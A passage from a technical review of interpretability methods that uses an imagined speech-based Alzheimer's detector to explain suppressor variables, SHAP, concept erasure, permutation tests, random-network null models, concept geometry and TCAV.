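The sum runs over all sets S of dimensions that leave out i, and f(S) is the expected score given the values of the dimensions in S. The factorials count the orders in which exactly the dimensions in S come before i. A recording's SHAP values add up to the difference between its score and the average score.

To compute f(S), one has to fill in the dimensions that are still unknown. Lundberg and Lee define SHAP with the values one would expect given the known dimensions, but for practical calculations they often assume that the dimensions are independent. For a linear model, the result is then

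φᵢ = wᵢ(xᵢ − mean of xᵢ)

which is the weight again, multiplied by how unusual the recording is on that dimension.

A recording with s = 1 and d = 3 has x₁ = 4 and x₂ = 3, and its score is 1. If both dimensions average zero, revealing x₁ first moves the expected score from 0 to 4, and revealing x₂ then moves it to 1. In the other order, the expected score moves from 0 to −3 and then to 1. x₁ contributes 4 and x₂ contributes −3 in both orders, so these are their SHAP values. Analysts usually rank dimensions by their average absolute SHAP value over many recordings. If s and d are normally distributed with variances of 1 and 9, these averages are 2.5 for x₁ and 2.4 for x₂, so the dimension without any signal looks almost as important as the one that contains it.

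Taking the correlation into account does not solve the problem. Someone who knows only that x₁ is 4 should expect a score of 0.4, because most of the 4 is probably disturbance. Knowing only x₂ leaves the expected score at 0, and knowing both gives 1. If we average how much each value changes the expected score when it is learned first and when it is learned second, x₁ gets 0.7 and x₂ gets 0.3. The suppressor, x₂, still gets credit, which is now positive instead of negative.

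SHAP values can easily mislead. *cc-Shapley* (Martin and Haufe, 2026) simulates patients who eat breakfast before a diabetes test. Their blood glucose rises with diabetes and with the carbohydrates in the breakfast, which are unrelated to whether a patient has diabetes. SHAP gives carbohydrates a negative value, which wrongly suggests that a large breakfast protects against diabetes. The value is negative because a large breakfast explains a high glucose reading, making diabetes a less likely explanation.

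### Which methods credit a suppressor

*Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues, 2023) works out what common explanation methods return for a problem with one informative feature and one suppressor. It derives the best possible classifier and calculates most of the importance scores exactly. Most methods gave the suppressor some importance whenever the noise in the two features was correlated.

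| Method | What it measures for each feature | Importance of the suppressor |
|---|---|---|
| Weight or gradient | Change in output per unit of change in the feature | Not zero |
| Permutation importance | Added error after shuffling the feature's values between inputs | Not zero |
| Pixel flipping | Added error after deleting the feature | Not zero |
| SHAP | Average change in expected output when the feature becomes known | Not zero |
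| LIME | Weight in a linear model that imitates the classifier near one input | Not zero |
| Integrated gradients | Gradient added up along a path from a reference input | Not zero |
| Counterfactuals | Change in the feature on the shortest route to a different verdict | Not zero |
| Pattern | Covariance between the feature and the output | Zero |
| M-plot | Average output among inputs that share a value of the feature | Zero |
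| FIRM | How much that average output varies | Zero |

Researchers often test an explanation by deleting the features it ranks highest and checking that accuracy falls. This test can't identify a suppressor, because deleting a suppressor also lowers accuracy. In the example above, shuffling x₂ adds 18 to the mean squared error and shuffling x₁ adds 20.

Wilming and colleagues also point out that these methods do not distinguish suppressors from confounds. *Feature salience* (2026) gives the example of a watermark on an image. An explanation may highlight the watermark because the model treats it as a clue to the label, or because the model has to cancel its effect on the pixels. A high score for microphone hiss could mean that a speech detector exploits the clinic's recording conditions, which is a serious fault, or that it corrects for them, which may be an advantage.

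Wilming and colleagues count a feature as important only if it is statistically associated with the label. One can object that this definition guarantees failure for any method that describes the model's arithmetic. They call the definition tentative and acknowledge that it considers one feature at a time. Martin and Haufe explain why that is a limitation. In an adapted version of their example, two features are each 1 or −1 at random and the label is their product. Neither feature alone is informative about the label, but together they determine it, so a pattern would miss both. (Martin and Haufe use 0 and 1, which makes each feature informative on its own.)

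### How the score is computed and where the signal is

The weights (1, −1) describe exactly how the detector computes its score. If x₂ failed and always returned zero, the score would become s + d, and the detector would get much worse. An engineer who wants to know which inputs the detector depends on should therefore look at the weights, not the pattern. But it is a mistake to read the weights as showing which inputs contain the signal.

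Haufe and colleagues illustrate the difference with two uses of brain recordings. A device for communicating with a paralysed patient needs a filter that extracts the patient's intention accurately, and it does not matter if some weights fall on channels that only help to cancel noise. A surgeon deciding where to cut needs to know where a function is located, and could remove the wrong tissue by relying on those weights.

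Chen and colleagues make a similar distinction between two versions of SHAP. The interventional version, which they call "true to the model", ignores correlations between features when it fills in unknown ones. The observational version, which they call "true to the data", takes those correlations into account. They tested both on a model that predicts whether borrowers will default, setting each applicant's highest-ranked features to their average values one by one. The predicted risk fell much further with the interventional ranking, so that ranking suits an applicant who wants to know what would change the bank's decision.

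The observational version was better for learning about the world. Chen and colleagues took real gene-expression data from leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes. They fitted a Lasso model and ranked the genes by each version. The observational ranking recovered more of the 40 because it spread credit among correlated genes when the Lasso model used only one of them.

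The observational version can also give credit to a feature that is not an input to the model. Chen and colleagues trained a model to predict deaths within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist size. Body mass index was not an input, but it received credit because it correlates with the inputs. Patterns can mislead readers about a detector in the same way. If a third dimension, x₃, were an exact copy of s and had a weight of zero, its entry in the pattern would still be 1.

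Saying that the detector detects hesitant speech through dimension 417 implies both that the dimension contributes to the score and that its values differ between patients and controls. A large weight supports only the first claim.

### Attempts to stop crediting suppressors

Suppressors depend on correlation, so one remedy is to whiten the data before training, which removes the correlation. In *The effect of whitening on explanation performance*, Clark, Karastoyanov and colleagues (2026) tested five whitening transformations (one of them only approximate) with 16 explanation methods. Their classifiers distinguished small block shapes on noisy backgrounds, so the researchers knew which pixels should count as important. Correlated backgrounds made the explanations less accurate. The three best transformations brought average explanation accuracy nearly back to the level for uncorrelated backgrounds,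 but the benefit varied between explanation methods and models.

Whitening makes weights easier to interpret by changing what the dimensions are. If the disturbance has variance 9, a whitening that keeps the new dimensions as close as possible to the old ones turns x₁ and x₂ into

x₁′ = 0.8s + 0.2d

x₂′ = −0.6s + 0.27d

The weights that recover s are now (0.8, −0.6), the same as the pattern, and they describe the new dimensions correctly. But unlike x₂, x₂′ contains the signal, so an analyst who applied x₂'s label to x₂′ would make a new mistake.

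Martin and Haufe instead change how SHAP treats the other features. Their version calculates what would happen if someone set those features to given values rather than observing them. A glucose reading set by hand is not evidence about diabetes, so the size of the breakfast no longer matters and gets a value of zero. The calculation requires a diagram of what causes what, which nobody has for the 1,024 dimensions of a speech network.

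The example with x₁ and x₂, like most of these examples, involves a linear model. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen, 2025) extends patterns to non-linear models with a method called PatternLocal. Like LIME, it fits a linear model that imitates the classifier near one input. It then takes real training examples, gives more weight to those close to the input, and measures how each feature varies with the linear model's output. This amounts to computing a pattern for the neighbourhood of that input. The method uses the model's output rather than the true label because a pattern computed from the label would describe the task instead of the model.

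In one example, the three features are s₁ + d, s₂ − d and d, and the label depends on whether s₁ and s₂ have the same sign. The third feature is a suppressor. LIME, SHAP and plain gradients all give it substantial importance, and PatternLocal gives it almost none.

On a larger benchmark of block shapes, PatternLocal clearly outperformed the other explanation methods in the non-linear tasks. But when the shapes could appear anywhere on a correlated background, it did no better than simple edge detectors, which highlight outlines without using the model. Gjølbye and colleagues also tuned every method's settings against the known answers, which an analyst of patients' speech would not have. PatternLocal also needs enough training examples near each input, which is hard to achieve with 200 recordings in 1,024 dimensions.

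### Erasing a concept from an embedding

The difference between filter and pattern also matters when researchers remove a concept from an embedding, for example to test whether a detector works without it. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (Fel, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) shows that another linear probe can still recover the concept after the filter direction is removed, but not after the pattern direction is removed.

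The two-dimensional example makes the reason visible. Let s now be the concept to erase, with the filter (1, −1) and the pattern (1, 0). Removing the filter direction means subtracting from each embedding its component along (1, −1), which is (s/2, −s/2):

(s + d, d) − (s/2, −s/2) = (s/2 + d, s/2 + d)

The original probe now always returns zero because the two dimensions are equal. But both still contain s/2, so a new probe can detect s. Each dimension's correlation with s is 0.16 if the disturbance has variance 9 and 0.45 if it has variance 1.

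Removing the pattern direction sets the first dimension to zero and leaves (0, d), which contains nothing of s. LEACE, an existing erasure method, removes less. It uses the filter to measure how much of the concept is present and subtracts that amount along the pattern, which here gives (d, d).

Fel and colleagues apply the same reasoning to detectors that should not respond to a concept. When s rises by 1, the embedding moves by the pattern (1, 0), so a linear detector's score is independent of s only if its weights are at right angles to that pattern. Weights of (1, 1) are at right angles to the filter, but they give a score of s + 2d, which still depends on s.

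Fel and colleagues tested this on photographs of birds. In the training images, every landbird appeared on land and every waterbird over water, so a classifier could succeed using only the background. They kept a pretrained image network fixed and trained a classifier on its embeddings, with a penalty for responding to the background along a chosen direction. They measured accuracy on the worst-scoring of the four combinations of bird and background. When the penalty acted along a filter, accuracy was about 61% for a linear classifier and 63% for a non-linear one. When it acted along the pattern, which they estimated as the difference between the average embeddings for water and land, accuracy was above 94% for both.

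That estimate used photographs of 64 birds, each shown on both backgrounds, so only the background differed between the two groups. A difference of averages is a concept's pattern only if the concept varies independently of everything else in the embedding. If the hesitant speakers in a collection are also older, the difference between hesitant and fluent recordings will include age, and erasing that difference will remove some information about both hesitancy and age.

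Erasure along the pattern also removes only what a linear probe can detect. In another experiment, Fel and colleagues applied LEACE at an intermediate layer while the whole image network continued to train. At that layer, the original linear probe for the background fell to an AUROC of 0.44 and a newly trained one reached only 0.59, but a non-linear probe still scored above 0.98. Land and water backgrounds now had the same average embedding, but their embeddings varied around it in different directions. Within two layers, the network had converted this difference back into a form that linear probes could detect.

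## How often dimensions match concepts by chance

The developers of the imagined detector found the match between dimension 417 and silence by searching, and a large enough search will find matches even in pure noise. Suppose they have 300 recordings, each of a different speaker, and correlate each of the 1,024 dimensions with each of the 88 acoustic measures in eGeMAPS, a standard set that *Bias and Fairness in Self-Supervised Acoustic Representations for Cognitive Impairment Detection* (2026) used alongside wav2vec 2.0 embeddings. That makes 1,024 × 88 = 90,112 correlations.

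Even if no dimension were related to any measure, correlations over 300 recordings would typically differ from zero by about 0.06. Unrelated quantities produce a correlation beyond ±0.113 about 5% of the time (p < 0.05), so about 4,500 of the 90,112 correlations would be "significant" by chance. If the tests were independent, the strongest correlation would be near 0.25.

The correlation of 0.6 between dimension 417 and silence is far above that, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. A correlation of 0.2 from the same search would not be evidence of a real relation.

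### Correcting for the search

The tests are not independent, because many of the 88 measures are closely related (several describe loudness, for instance) and embedding dimensions also correlate with each other. This overlap leaves the expected number of false matches at 4,500 but makes the actual number much less predictable. If the tests were independent, the count would nearly always fall within about 130 of 4,500. Because they overlap, one chance match tends to come with others, so a count of 9,000 could still be due to chance. The strongest match tends to be weaker than 0.25, because overlapping tests provide fewer independent chances for a strong match. If the 90,112 tests were equivalent to 1,000 independent ones, it would be near 0.19.

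The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 0.05 threshold by the number of tests. Here it would accept only correlations beyond about ±0.28. It works for any amount of overlap, but is stricter than necessary when the overlap is large. The Benjamini–Hochberg correction is more lenient. It is designed to keep the expected share of false matches among reported matches below 5%, but some patterns of overlap can break that guarantee.

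A permutation test takes the overlap into account without anyone having to describe it:

1. Shuffle which embedding goes with which recording's acoustic measures, keeping each embedding and each set of 88 measures intact.
2. Compute all 90,112 correlations and write down the strongest.
3. Repeat this 999 times.
4. Count the shuffles whose strongest correlation is at least as strong as the real one, add 1, and divide by 1,000. The result is the p-value.

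Shuffling breaks any relation between the embeddings and the measures but preserves the relations among the embedding dimensions and among the measures. Comparing the real maximum with the maxima from shuffled data corrects for the search. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026) explains this correction for a similar search over learned features.

Each shuffled analysis has to repeat every step of the original analysis. *Interpretable machine learning predicts Parkinson's disease severity using motion-corrected QSM MRI* (2026) reran the tuning, fitting and evaluation of its model for each of 200 shuffles of the patients' outcomes. *Excess Separability* (2026), which uses probes to look for leaked test questions in language models, also refits its probe to every set of shuffled labels. An analyst who tuned the model only on the real labels would get a p-value that was too small.

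Shuffling also assumes that the items are interchangeable, which is false when they come in groups. *A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures* (2026) compared several metrics with the transfer scores of 21 language models. One metric had a rank correlation of 0.84 with those scores, and shuffling the scores across all the models gave a p-value of 0.0001. When scores were shuffled only between models of the same family, the p-value rose to 0.405. The metric distinguished between model families, but there was no good evidence that it was related to transfer scores within a family. Another metric, with a correlation of 0.90, had a p-value of 0.014 when scores were shuffled only within families.

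In clinical speech, the groups are speakers. Piao and colleagues' match of 0.81 came from recordings of only four people. If all of a person's recordings were alike, there would be only four data points. Over four points, the correlation between two unrelated, normally distributed quantities is equally likely to fall anywhere between −1 and 1, so about one pair in five would exceed 0.81 in either direction. Recordings of one person do vary, so a chance match is less likely than this, but a calculation that treats hundreds of recordings as hundreds of people will greatly underestimate its probability.

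### Why a linear rule can fit any labels

Searching for a weighted combination of dimensions, instead of a single dimension, makes chance matches easier still. Suppose the developers want a linear rule that gives every ill speaker a score of exactly 1 and every healthy speaker a score of exactly −1. Each recording contributes one equation,

w·hᵢ + b = yᵢ

where hᵢ is its embedding and yᵢ is 1 or −1. That makes 300 equations with 1,025 unknowns, the 1,024 weights and the constant. The equations have a solution for every possible choice of labels, provided that the points are in general position. Here this means that no embedding is an exact weighted average of the others, even allowing negative weights, and measured data almost always satisfy it.

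In two dimensions, a straight line can separate three points by label however they are labelled, as long as the points don't all lie on one line. A line can't always separate four points, for example when opposite corners of a square share a label. In 1,024 dimensions, a perfect split is guaranteed for up to 1,025 points. With 2,050 points, half of all possible labellings still allow one.

The developers would therefore be just as certain to get a perfect fit to 300 training recordings if they replaced the diagnoses with coin tosses. The direction w from such a fit may look meaningful when someone plays the recordings at its two ends, because the fit placed those recordings there.

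This problem also affects correlations, though less severely. Nguyen and colleagues compared embeddings with acoustic measures using PWCCA. For a single measure, this amounts to finding the weighted combination of dimensions that correlates best with it. With 1,024 dimensions and 3,000 time steps, the number in a minute of speech, the best combination would reach a correlation of about 0.58 with a completely unrelated measure if the time steps were independent. With a hundred times as much data, it would reach only 0.06. Neighbouring time steps sound alike, so they provide less information than independent ones. Making these chance correlations negligible therefore requires a lot of speech or a test on held-out speakers.

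### The dead salmon and the random network

In 2009, Bennett and colleagues put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people in emotional social situations. Analysis methods common at the time found spots in the salmon's brain whose activity significantly predicted these situations. The analysis had tested a great many small volumes of the brain without correcting for the number of tests.

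*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, first posted in December 2025, repeats the exercise with a BERT model that has random weights and so has learned nothing. The model processed 300 sentences from film reviews, and each sentence's token vectors were averaged into one embedding. Several principal components (the directions in which the embeddings vary most) correlated with whether a review was positive. A simple probe also predicted sentiment better than chance under cross-validation, which tests it only on sentences it wasn't trained on.

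The correlations need a correction for multiple tests, because 300 sentences can yield up to 299 principal components, and about 15 of those would pass the 5% threshold by chance. The correction does not affect the probe's accuracy, which is a single result on held-out data. That accuracy reflects a real pattern, because a random network responds consistently to the word "terrible" even though it has not learned what the word means.

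In a simplified network, each word has a random vector of length 1 with 768 dimensions, and a sentence's embedding is the average of its words' vectors. The dot product of that embedding with the vector for "terrible" gives a score for whether the sentence contains the word. In a sentence of 20 different words, "terrible" contributes 1/20 = 0.05 to the score if it is present. The other 19 words have nearly perpendicular vectors and together contribute only about ±0.008. A linear probe can therefore detect which words a sentence contains and learn from the labels which of them go with bad reviews, even though the word vectors contain no information about sentiment.

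This case is harder than the salmon because the effect would replicate on new reviews and beat any number of shuffled labels. *Vision Transformers Learn Word Meaning from Images Alone* (2026) measured how similarly pairs of networks arrange the same words, and compared each result with 1,000 shuffles of the word labels. Every comparison, including those with an untrained network, beat all 1,000 shuffles and remained significant after the Benjamini–Hochberg correction. Beating chance is therefore not evidence that a network has learned anything.

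### Choosing a null model

The remedy that *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* proposes is to run the same analysis on a null model, a system that is known to lack the claimed structure, and to see whether the real network does better. The p-value comes from the same formula as in a permutation test, with random networks in place of shuffles. Different null models answer different questions:

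| Null model | What it preserves | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffled labels | The trained network and its embeddings | Do the embeddings have any relation to the concept? |
| All weights random | The architecture and the inputs | Did training contribute anything? |
| One block of layers random | The rest of the trained network | Did the training of that block contribute? |
| Randomly rotated embeddings | All distances and angles | Is the finding specific to individual dimensions? |
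| Partly trained network | The earlier part of training | Did the finding depend on later training? |

An experiment on geography shows why the choice of baseline matters. Earlier research had found that linear probes can predict a place's latitude and longitude from a language model's embedding of its name. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* compares Pythia-160m with 100 copies that have randomized layers but keep the trained vectors assigned to each token before the first layer. A probe on those vectors alone explained about 45% of the variation in coordinates, about 100 standard deviations above random guessing. After the vectors passed through the random layers, a probe still explained about 38%. The early trained layers did only slightly better than the random ones, but by the last layer the gap was about 25 standard deviations.

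So the model's layers add some spatial structure, but most of what a probe finds is present before the layers process the input. With guessing as the baseline, all of it would have seemed to come from the layers. Because the null model keeps the trained token vectors, it cannot show how much of the structure in those vectors comes from training. Measuring that would require a network with every weight randomized.

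For dimension 417, the most relevant null model is random rotation. The developers could randomly rotate the embeddings many times, each time finding the new dimension that best matches silence. If the best match is often 0.6 or higher, the embedding contains information about silence, but there is no reason to single out dimension 417. De Varda and colleagues used this kind of null model when they compared the dimensions of different language models. Random rotation can't test a ridge probe, because the probe scores the same in every coordinate system.

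Limited compute is a weak reason to skip these tests. Rotating stored embeddings or shuffling labels requires no retraining, and 20 draws from a null model are enough to reach a p-value of 1/21, or 0.048.

### Predicting lists of properties

Analysts also interpret embeddings by mapping them to long lists of named properties, as one might map speech embeddings to all 88 acoustic measures at once. In *Prediction is not Explanation*, Herasimchyk, Abdelhalim and colleagues (2025) tested this practice on BERT's word embeddings, using three collections of properties that people had assigned to words. The McRae and Buchanan collections list features, such as "bird" for "raven", and most words lack most features. In the Binder collection, people rated every word on 62 scales, such as brightness and taste.

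The usual method fits a model to some of the words and scores its predictions for the rest. For McRae and Buchanan, the score (F1) measures how well the ten top-ranked features agree with the listed ones, and for Binder it is a rank correlation. Herasimchyk and colleagues compared the real collections with several meaningless ones:

| What the model had to predict | McRae | Buchanan | Binder |
|---|---|---|---|
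| Real properties | 0.25 | 0.18 | 0.74 |
| Real properties, with the properties themselves as input | 0.27 | 0.22 | 0.90 |
| Random features, as many per word as in the original | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.30 |
| Difference in length between the word and the property's name | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.71 |
| Random numbers | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

Randomly assigned features reach 0.10, so 0.25 is less impressive than it looks against the usual baseline in the bottom row. Nothing in an embedding can help predict randomly assigned features for new words, so the 0.10 presumably comes from guessing features that are common overall. Even perfect information gives only 0.27 (second row), partly because 67% of the McRae features each belong to only one word, so a model cannot learn them from other words.

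The Binder result is the most troubling because a model predicts the difference in length between a word, such as "raven", and the name of a scale, such as "taste", about as well as it predicts real ratings. Herasimchyk and colleagues suspect that the many tied values cause this. Word length probably also contributes, since words of similar length produce nearly the same ranking of the 62 scales, so a model can score well by giving every word roughly the average ranking.

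They conclude that the mapping captures which words are similar, but not which properties make them similar. They also measured how well the predictions preserved each word's ten nearest neighbours. The real Binder ratings scored 0.56, the length differences 0.30 and random numbers 0.19, which supports the conclusion about similarity.

Another of their tests is less convincing. They replaced the category of each McRae word at random, so that a raven might become a fruit or a building, and the score fell only from 0.25 to 0.23. But "raven" has three category features, and McRae words have about 13 features on average, so most of each word's features stayed correct. Scoring the category features separately would have been a fairer test. The real features scored 0.25 and the random ones 0.10, so the embeddings do contain relevant information, but the score can't show that they contain any particular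 property.

### Concept geometry from nonsense

The same dispute arose over the shapes that concepts form in a language model. In *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, Park, Choe and colleagues (2024) studied the vectors that Gemma-2B uses to score each possible next token. They whitened these vectors and estimated one vector for each of 957 categories from WordNet, a database that arranges words in a hierarchy. As their theory predicted, the vector for a category such as "animal" was nearly perpendicular to the step from it to the vector for a subcategory such as "mammal". The vectors for categories such as "mammal", "bird" and "fish" also formed the corners of a simplex, which is a triangle, a tetrahedron or a higher-dimensional equivalent.

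*The Geometry of Feelings and Nonsense in Large Language Models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, applied the original code to categories made of about 100 unrelated words each. The right angles and simplices appeared again. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* argues that both results are trivial in high-dimensional spaces. Two random directions in Gemma's 2,048 dimensions are nearly perpendicular, with a cosine typically within about 0.02 of zero. Any four points that don't lie in one plane form a tetrahedron, and a linear rule can split them under any labelling. One reader of the post who drew random tokens from Gemma's vocabulary also got simplices, but their corners were closer to the centre than those of the animal categories, so the size of a simplex may be meaningful even though its shape is not.

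There is a second reason for the right angles, which does not depend on random directions happening to be perpendicular. Take a nonsense category of six words, "dog", "sandwich", "running", "France", "scientist" and "diamond", with the first three as its subcategory. Suppose the six word vectors have length 1 and are at right angles, as whitening tends to make them, and represent each category by the average of its words (a simplification of the published method). Then

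parent · parent = 6 × (1/6 × 1/6) = 1/6

parent · child = 3 × (1/6 × 1/3) = 1/6

so parent · (child − parent) = 0. The right angle follows from the subcategory's words being part of the larger category, whatever the words mean.

Park replied under the post, conceded that the original experiments had lacked sufficient baselines, and described new ones. Park also disputed the post's claim that joy and sadness are perpendicular in the model, reporting a cosine of 0.22 when both vectors were properly estimated. The most informative new baseline estimates each category's vector from a separate random 70% of its words, so that the subcategory's sample no longer lies wholly inside the parent's. The cosine between the parent vector and the step from parent to subcategory then moved to about −0.2 with shuffled vectors but stayed near zero with the real ones.

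That result shows that the right angles are not only an artefact of high dimensions or shared words. It also shows that words in a category have something in common in Gemma's vectors, since two different samples of animals give nearly the same average. It is weaker evidence for the theory that the model arranges concepts this way so that it can change one without affecting another.

In *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, Nava and Wyart (2026) give a simpler explanation. Words that are close in WordNet's hierarchy tend to appear near each other in text, and this tendency falls roughly exponentially with distance in the hierarchy. Nava and Wyart built vectors from this rule alone, without a language model, and found the same near-right angles between a parent's vector and the step from it to a child's vector. Gemma's vectors also matched the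 rule's predictions much better than shuffled vectors did. So the geometry is real, but a model could acquire it just by learning which words occur together.

### Is a random network a fair comparison?

One objection is that random networks set too strict a standard. Random layers preserve much of their input, so a concept can be present in both the trained and the random network. For example, an untrained speech network may well have a dimension that tracks silence, since silence is easy to detect in the waveform. Even if it does, dimension 417 could still track silence in the trained network.

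This objection is correct about encoding, since a network can encode a concept even if training did not put it there. But analysts often want to claim more, for instance that the network has learned to recognise hesitation. That claim is about what training added, so it should be judged by the difference between the trained network and the random one.

For other purposes, a random network is too weak a comparison, and *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* itself calls correcting such artefacts "a very low bar". Training improves a network's representation of many things at once, so a trained speech network could represent speaking rate, age and accent better than a random one even if its detector uses none of them. Several incompatible explanations may also outperform the same null model.

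Comparing a network with a method that already works is a more demanding test. *A Negative-Control Protocol for Clinical EEG Foundation-Model Benchmarks* (2026) sets out a sequence of checks for claims about networks pretrained on recordings of the brain's electrical activity. The network must first outperform a strong set of handcrafted features, by more than the statistical uncertainty where the data allow an estimate. Its training data must also not include the patients under study. The protocol compares the network with a randomly initialized copy and with shuffled labels only after it passes both checks. For the imagined Alzheimer's detector, the handcrafted baseline could be a short program that measures pauses. If the detector performs no better than that program, it is at least plausible that it detects hesitation. If it performs much better, it must also be using something else.

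## Whether the detector uses a concept that its embedding encodes

If the match between dimension 417 and silence holds up in all of these comparisons, the embedding encodes something close to hesitation, but the detector's score may still not depend on it. The developers need to find out how the embedding changes when a speaker hesitates more, and whether that change affects the score.

### Making a direction from labelled examples

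The simplest method takes recordings with the concept and recordings without it, averages the embeddings in each group, and subtracts:

v = (average embedding with the concept) − (average embedding without it)

Another method trains a linear probe to tell the two groups apart and uses its weights as the direction. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, named such a direction a "concept activation vector" (CAV). For the concept "striped", they trained a linear classifier to separate pictures of striped things from random pictures, and took the vector perpendicular to the boundary. For some concepts, they used only 30 pictures from a search engine.

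A direction can be a poor measure of the concept it is named after. In *Adjusting Interpretable Dimensions in Embedding Space with Human Judgments*, Erk and Apidianaki (2024) studied directions made from pairs of opposites, such as "safe" and "dangerous". With one standard set of word embeddings, these directions ordered only 64% of word pairs as human raters did, where chance is about 50%. The size direction overestimated the size of bees and ants. Making the directions from human ratings as well as opposites raised the figure to 80%.

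The choice of contrasting examples also affects accuracy. Nicolson, Schut and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Explainability*, made directions for the features that doctors look for in possible melanomas. The classifiers behind these directions were only 50–65% accurate when the contrasting examples were random skin images, and 60–75% accurate when they were images labelled as lacking the feature. Classifiers for irrelevant things, such as a ruler in the picture, were 80–90% accurate.

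The two methods can also disagree about whether a detector uses a concept. In the earlier example, x₁ = s + d, x₂ = d and the weights are (1, −1), where d is room noise. The score is s, so the detector does not use the noise. Noisy and quiet recordings differ on average along (1, 1), and a step in that direction leaves the score unchanged. But a probe for noise needs only x₂, so its weights are (0, 1), and a step in that direction lowers the score by 1. An analyst who used the probe would wrongly report that the detector treats noise as evidence of health.

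*Navigating Neural Space* (2022) documents this problem in image classifiers. On artificial pictures of birds, directions taken from a classifier's weights gave noisy results. In one network, they made the overall sensitivity to wings negative when it should have been positive, while directions based on patterns gave the right sign.

### Measuring sensitivity with TCAV

Kim and colleagues' method, testing with concept activation vectors (TCAV), measures how much a small step along v changes the model's score f for a class:

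S(x) = ∇f(h) · v

Here h is the embedding of the input x, and ∇f(h) is the gradient, which lists how fast f changes with each dimension of h. The TCAV score is the share of inputs in a class for which S is positive. If it is near 1 for zebras and stripes, a small step towards "striped" raises the model's zebra score for almost every zebra picture.

This score is nearly useless for the imagined Alzheimer's detector. The gradient of a linear head is its weight vector w. S is therefore w·v for every recording, and the TCAV score can only be 0 or 1. The developers should look at w·v itself. *CEBaB* (2022), a benchmark for the effects of concepts on text models, also uses the size of the sensitivity instead of counting signs.

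Counting signs also causes problems in non-linear models. If a concept makes no difference, S is close to zero, and small errors in v determine its sign. Schnoor, Said and colleagues (2026) point out in *α-TCAV* that more examples improve the estimate of v, but the sign remains random. They replace each yes-or-no count with the probability that S is positive, so a doubtful case counts as about one half.

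Even a meaningless set of examples yields a direction, so Kim and colleagues added a significance test. They typically train the CAV 500 times, each time against a different batch of random examples, and use a t-test to check whether the average TCAV score differs from 0.5. The test's weakness is that every run uses the same concept examples.

Suppose someone picks 30 recordings at random and calls them a concept. Their average detector score will differ slightly from that of other recordings by chance, and this difference carries over into all 500 runs. If the detector is linear, the batches are equal in size and the direction is found by subtracting averages, a typical difference of one standard error makes S positive in 84% of runs, so the t-test would easily reject 0.5. By this calculation, about nine in ten meaningless concepts would pass. A sounder test would put 99 meaningless concepts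 through the same procedure and check whether the real concept's sensitivity is more extreme than nearly all of theirs.

### Concepts that occur together

Hesitant speakers in a clinical collection are often older, and this affects the direction. Suppose hesitation moves the embedding by (1, 0) and old age moves it by (0, 1). Half the speakers are hesitant, and 80% of the hesitant speakers are old but only 20% of the fluent ones. Subtracting averages gives

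hesitation: (1, 0) + (0.8 − 0.2) × (0, 1) = (1, 0.6)

age: (0, 1) + (0.8 − 0.2) × (1, 0) = (0.6, 1)

The two directions have a cosine of 0.88, although the underlying effects are at right angles. A detector that uses only age has the weights (0, 1), yet its sensitivity along the "hesitation" direction is 0.6. No significance test would reveal the error, because the detector is in fact sensitive along that direction and the error is in labeling it "hesitation".

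A concept's direction can capture things associated with that concept. When Kim and colleagues sorted pictures of stripes by similarity to the concept "CEO", the top three were pinstripes.

Nicolson and colleagues studied the effect on TCAV by training networks on artificial images of coloured, textured shapes. When colour and shape were independent, only "striped" and "triangle" had high TCAV scores across several layers for the class "striped triangles". In a second dataset, every red shape was a triangle, though triangles could have other colours, and "red" also scored high. The network classified all 2,374 test images with striped triangles correctly, so Nicolson and colleagues think it unlikely that the network used red.

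This is plausible but not conclusive. In the second dataset, red is a clue to a triangle, so a network could add to the score for red without making a mistake. Recolouring a triangle and checking whether the score changes would settle the question.

Erogullari, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2025), in *Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement*, try to separate such directions after the model is trained. They worked with 40 labelled attributes of celebrity photographs, in which beards and neckties, for example, often occur together. They adjust all the directions at once to minimize

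L = L_CAV + α‖CCᵀ − I‖²

The first term measures how well the directions fit the labelled examples. The rows of C are the directions, scaled to length 1, so CCᵀ contains the cosines between them. The second term is smallest when every cosine between different directions is zero, and α sets the weight of this term.

The directions became almost perfectly perpendicular, and on average they still separated their concepts about as well as before. Separation improved for some concepts, such as "pale skin", and worsened for others, such as "young". With a very large α, the directions no longer corresponded to their concepts. In an image generator, adding the original "necktie" direction to a face also added a moustache and glasses, while adding the adjusted direction mostly added the tie alone.

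In the example with hesitation and age, the nearest perpendicular pair to (1, 0.6) and (0.6, 1) is (1, 0) and (0, 1), which matches the true effects. But this works only because the true effects were perpendicular. If old age instead moved the embedding by (0.6, 0.8), the same procedure would turn the hesitation direction into (0.95, −0.32). A detector that ignores hesitation would then seem to treat it as evidence against illness. The wrong direction could still separate the labelled examples well, since those examples contain the same correlation. If the developers know the speakers' ages, it is safer to compare hesitant and fluent speakers of the same age.

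### A typical study of speech embeddings

Many studies skip concept directions and look at what the important dimensions can predict. Dixit, Catania and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Deep Learning Embeddings for Speech Emotion Recognition*, provide a clear example of this common practice. They used WavLM, a speech network similar to wav2vec 2.0, and averaged its output over time to get 1,024 dimensions per recording. The recordings came from two collections of acted emotional speech. Their analysis had four steps:

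1. Train a logistic regression for each emotion to distinguish it from neutral speech.
2. Rank the dimensions by SHAP and keep the smallest set of top dimensions that gives the best performance. This left between 20 and 130, depending on the emotion and the collection.
3. Use ridge regression to predict each eGeMAPS acoustic measure, once from all dimensions and once from the top ones.
4. Compare the prediction errors (RMSE, the root mean squared error) using a measure they call information increase.

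Information increase = (RMSE_all / RMSE_top) × (1 / RMSE_top)

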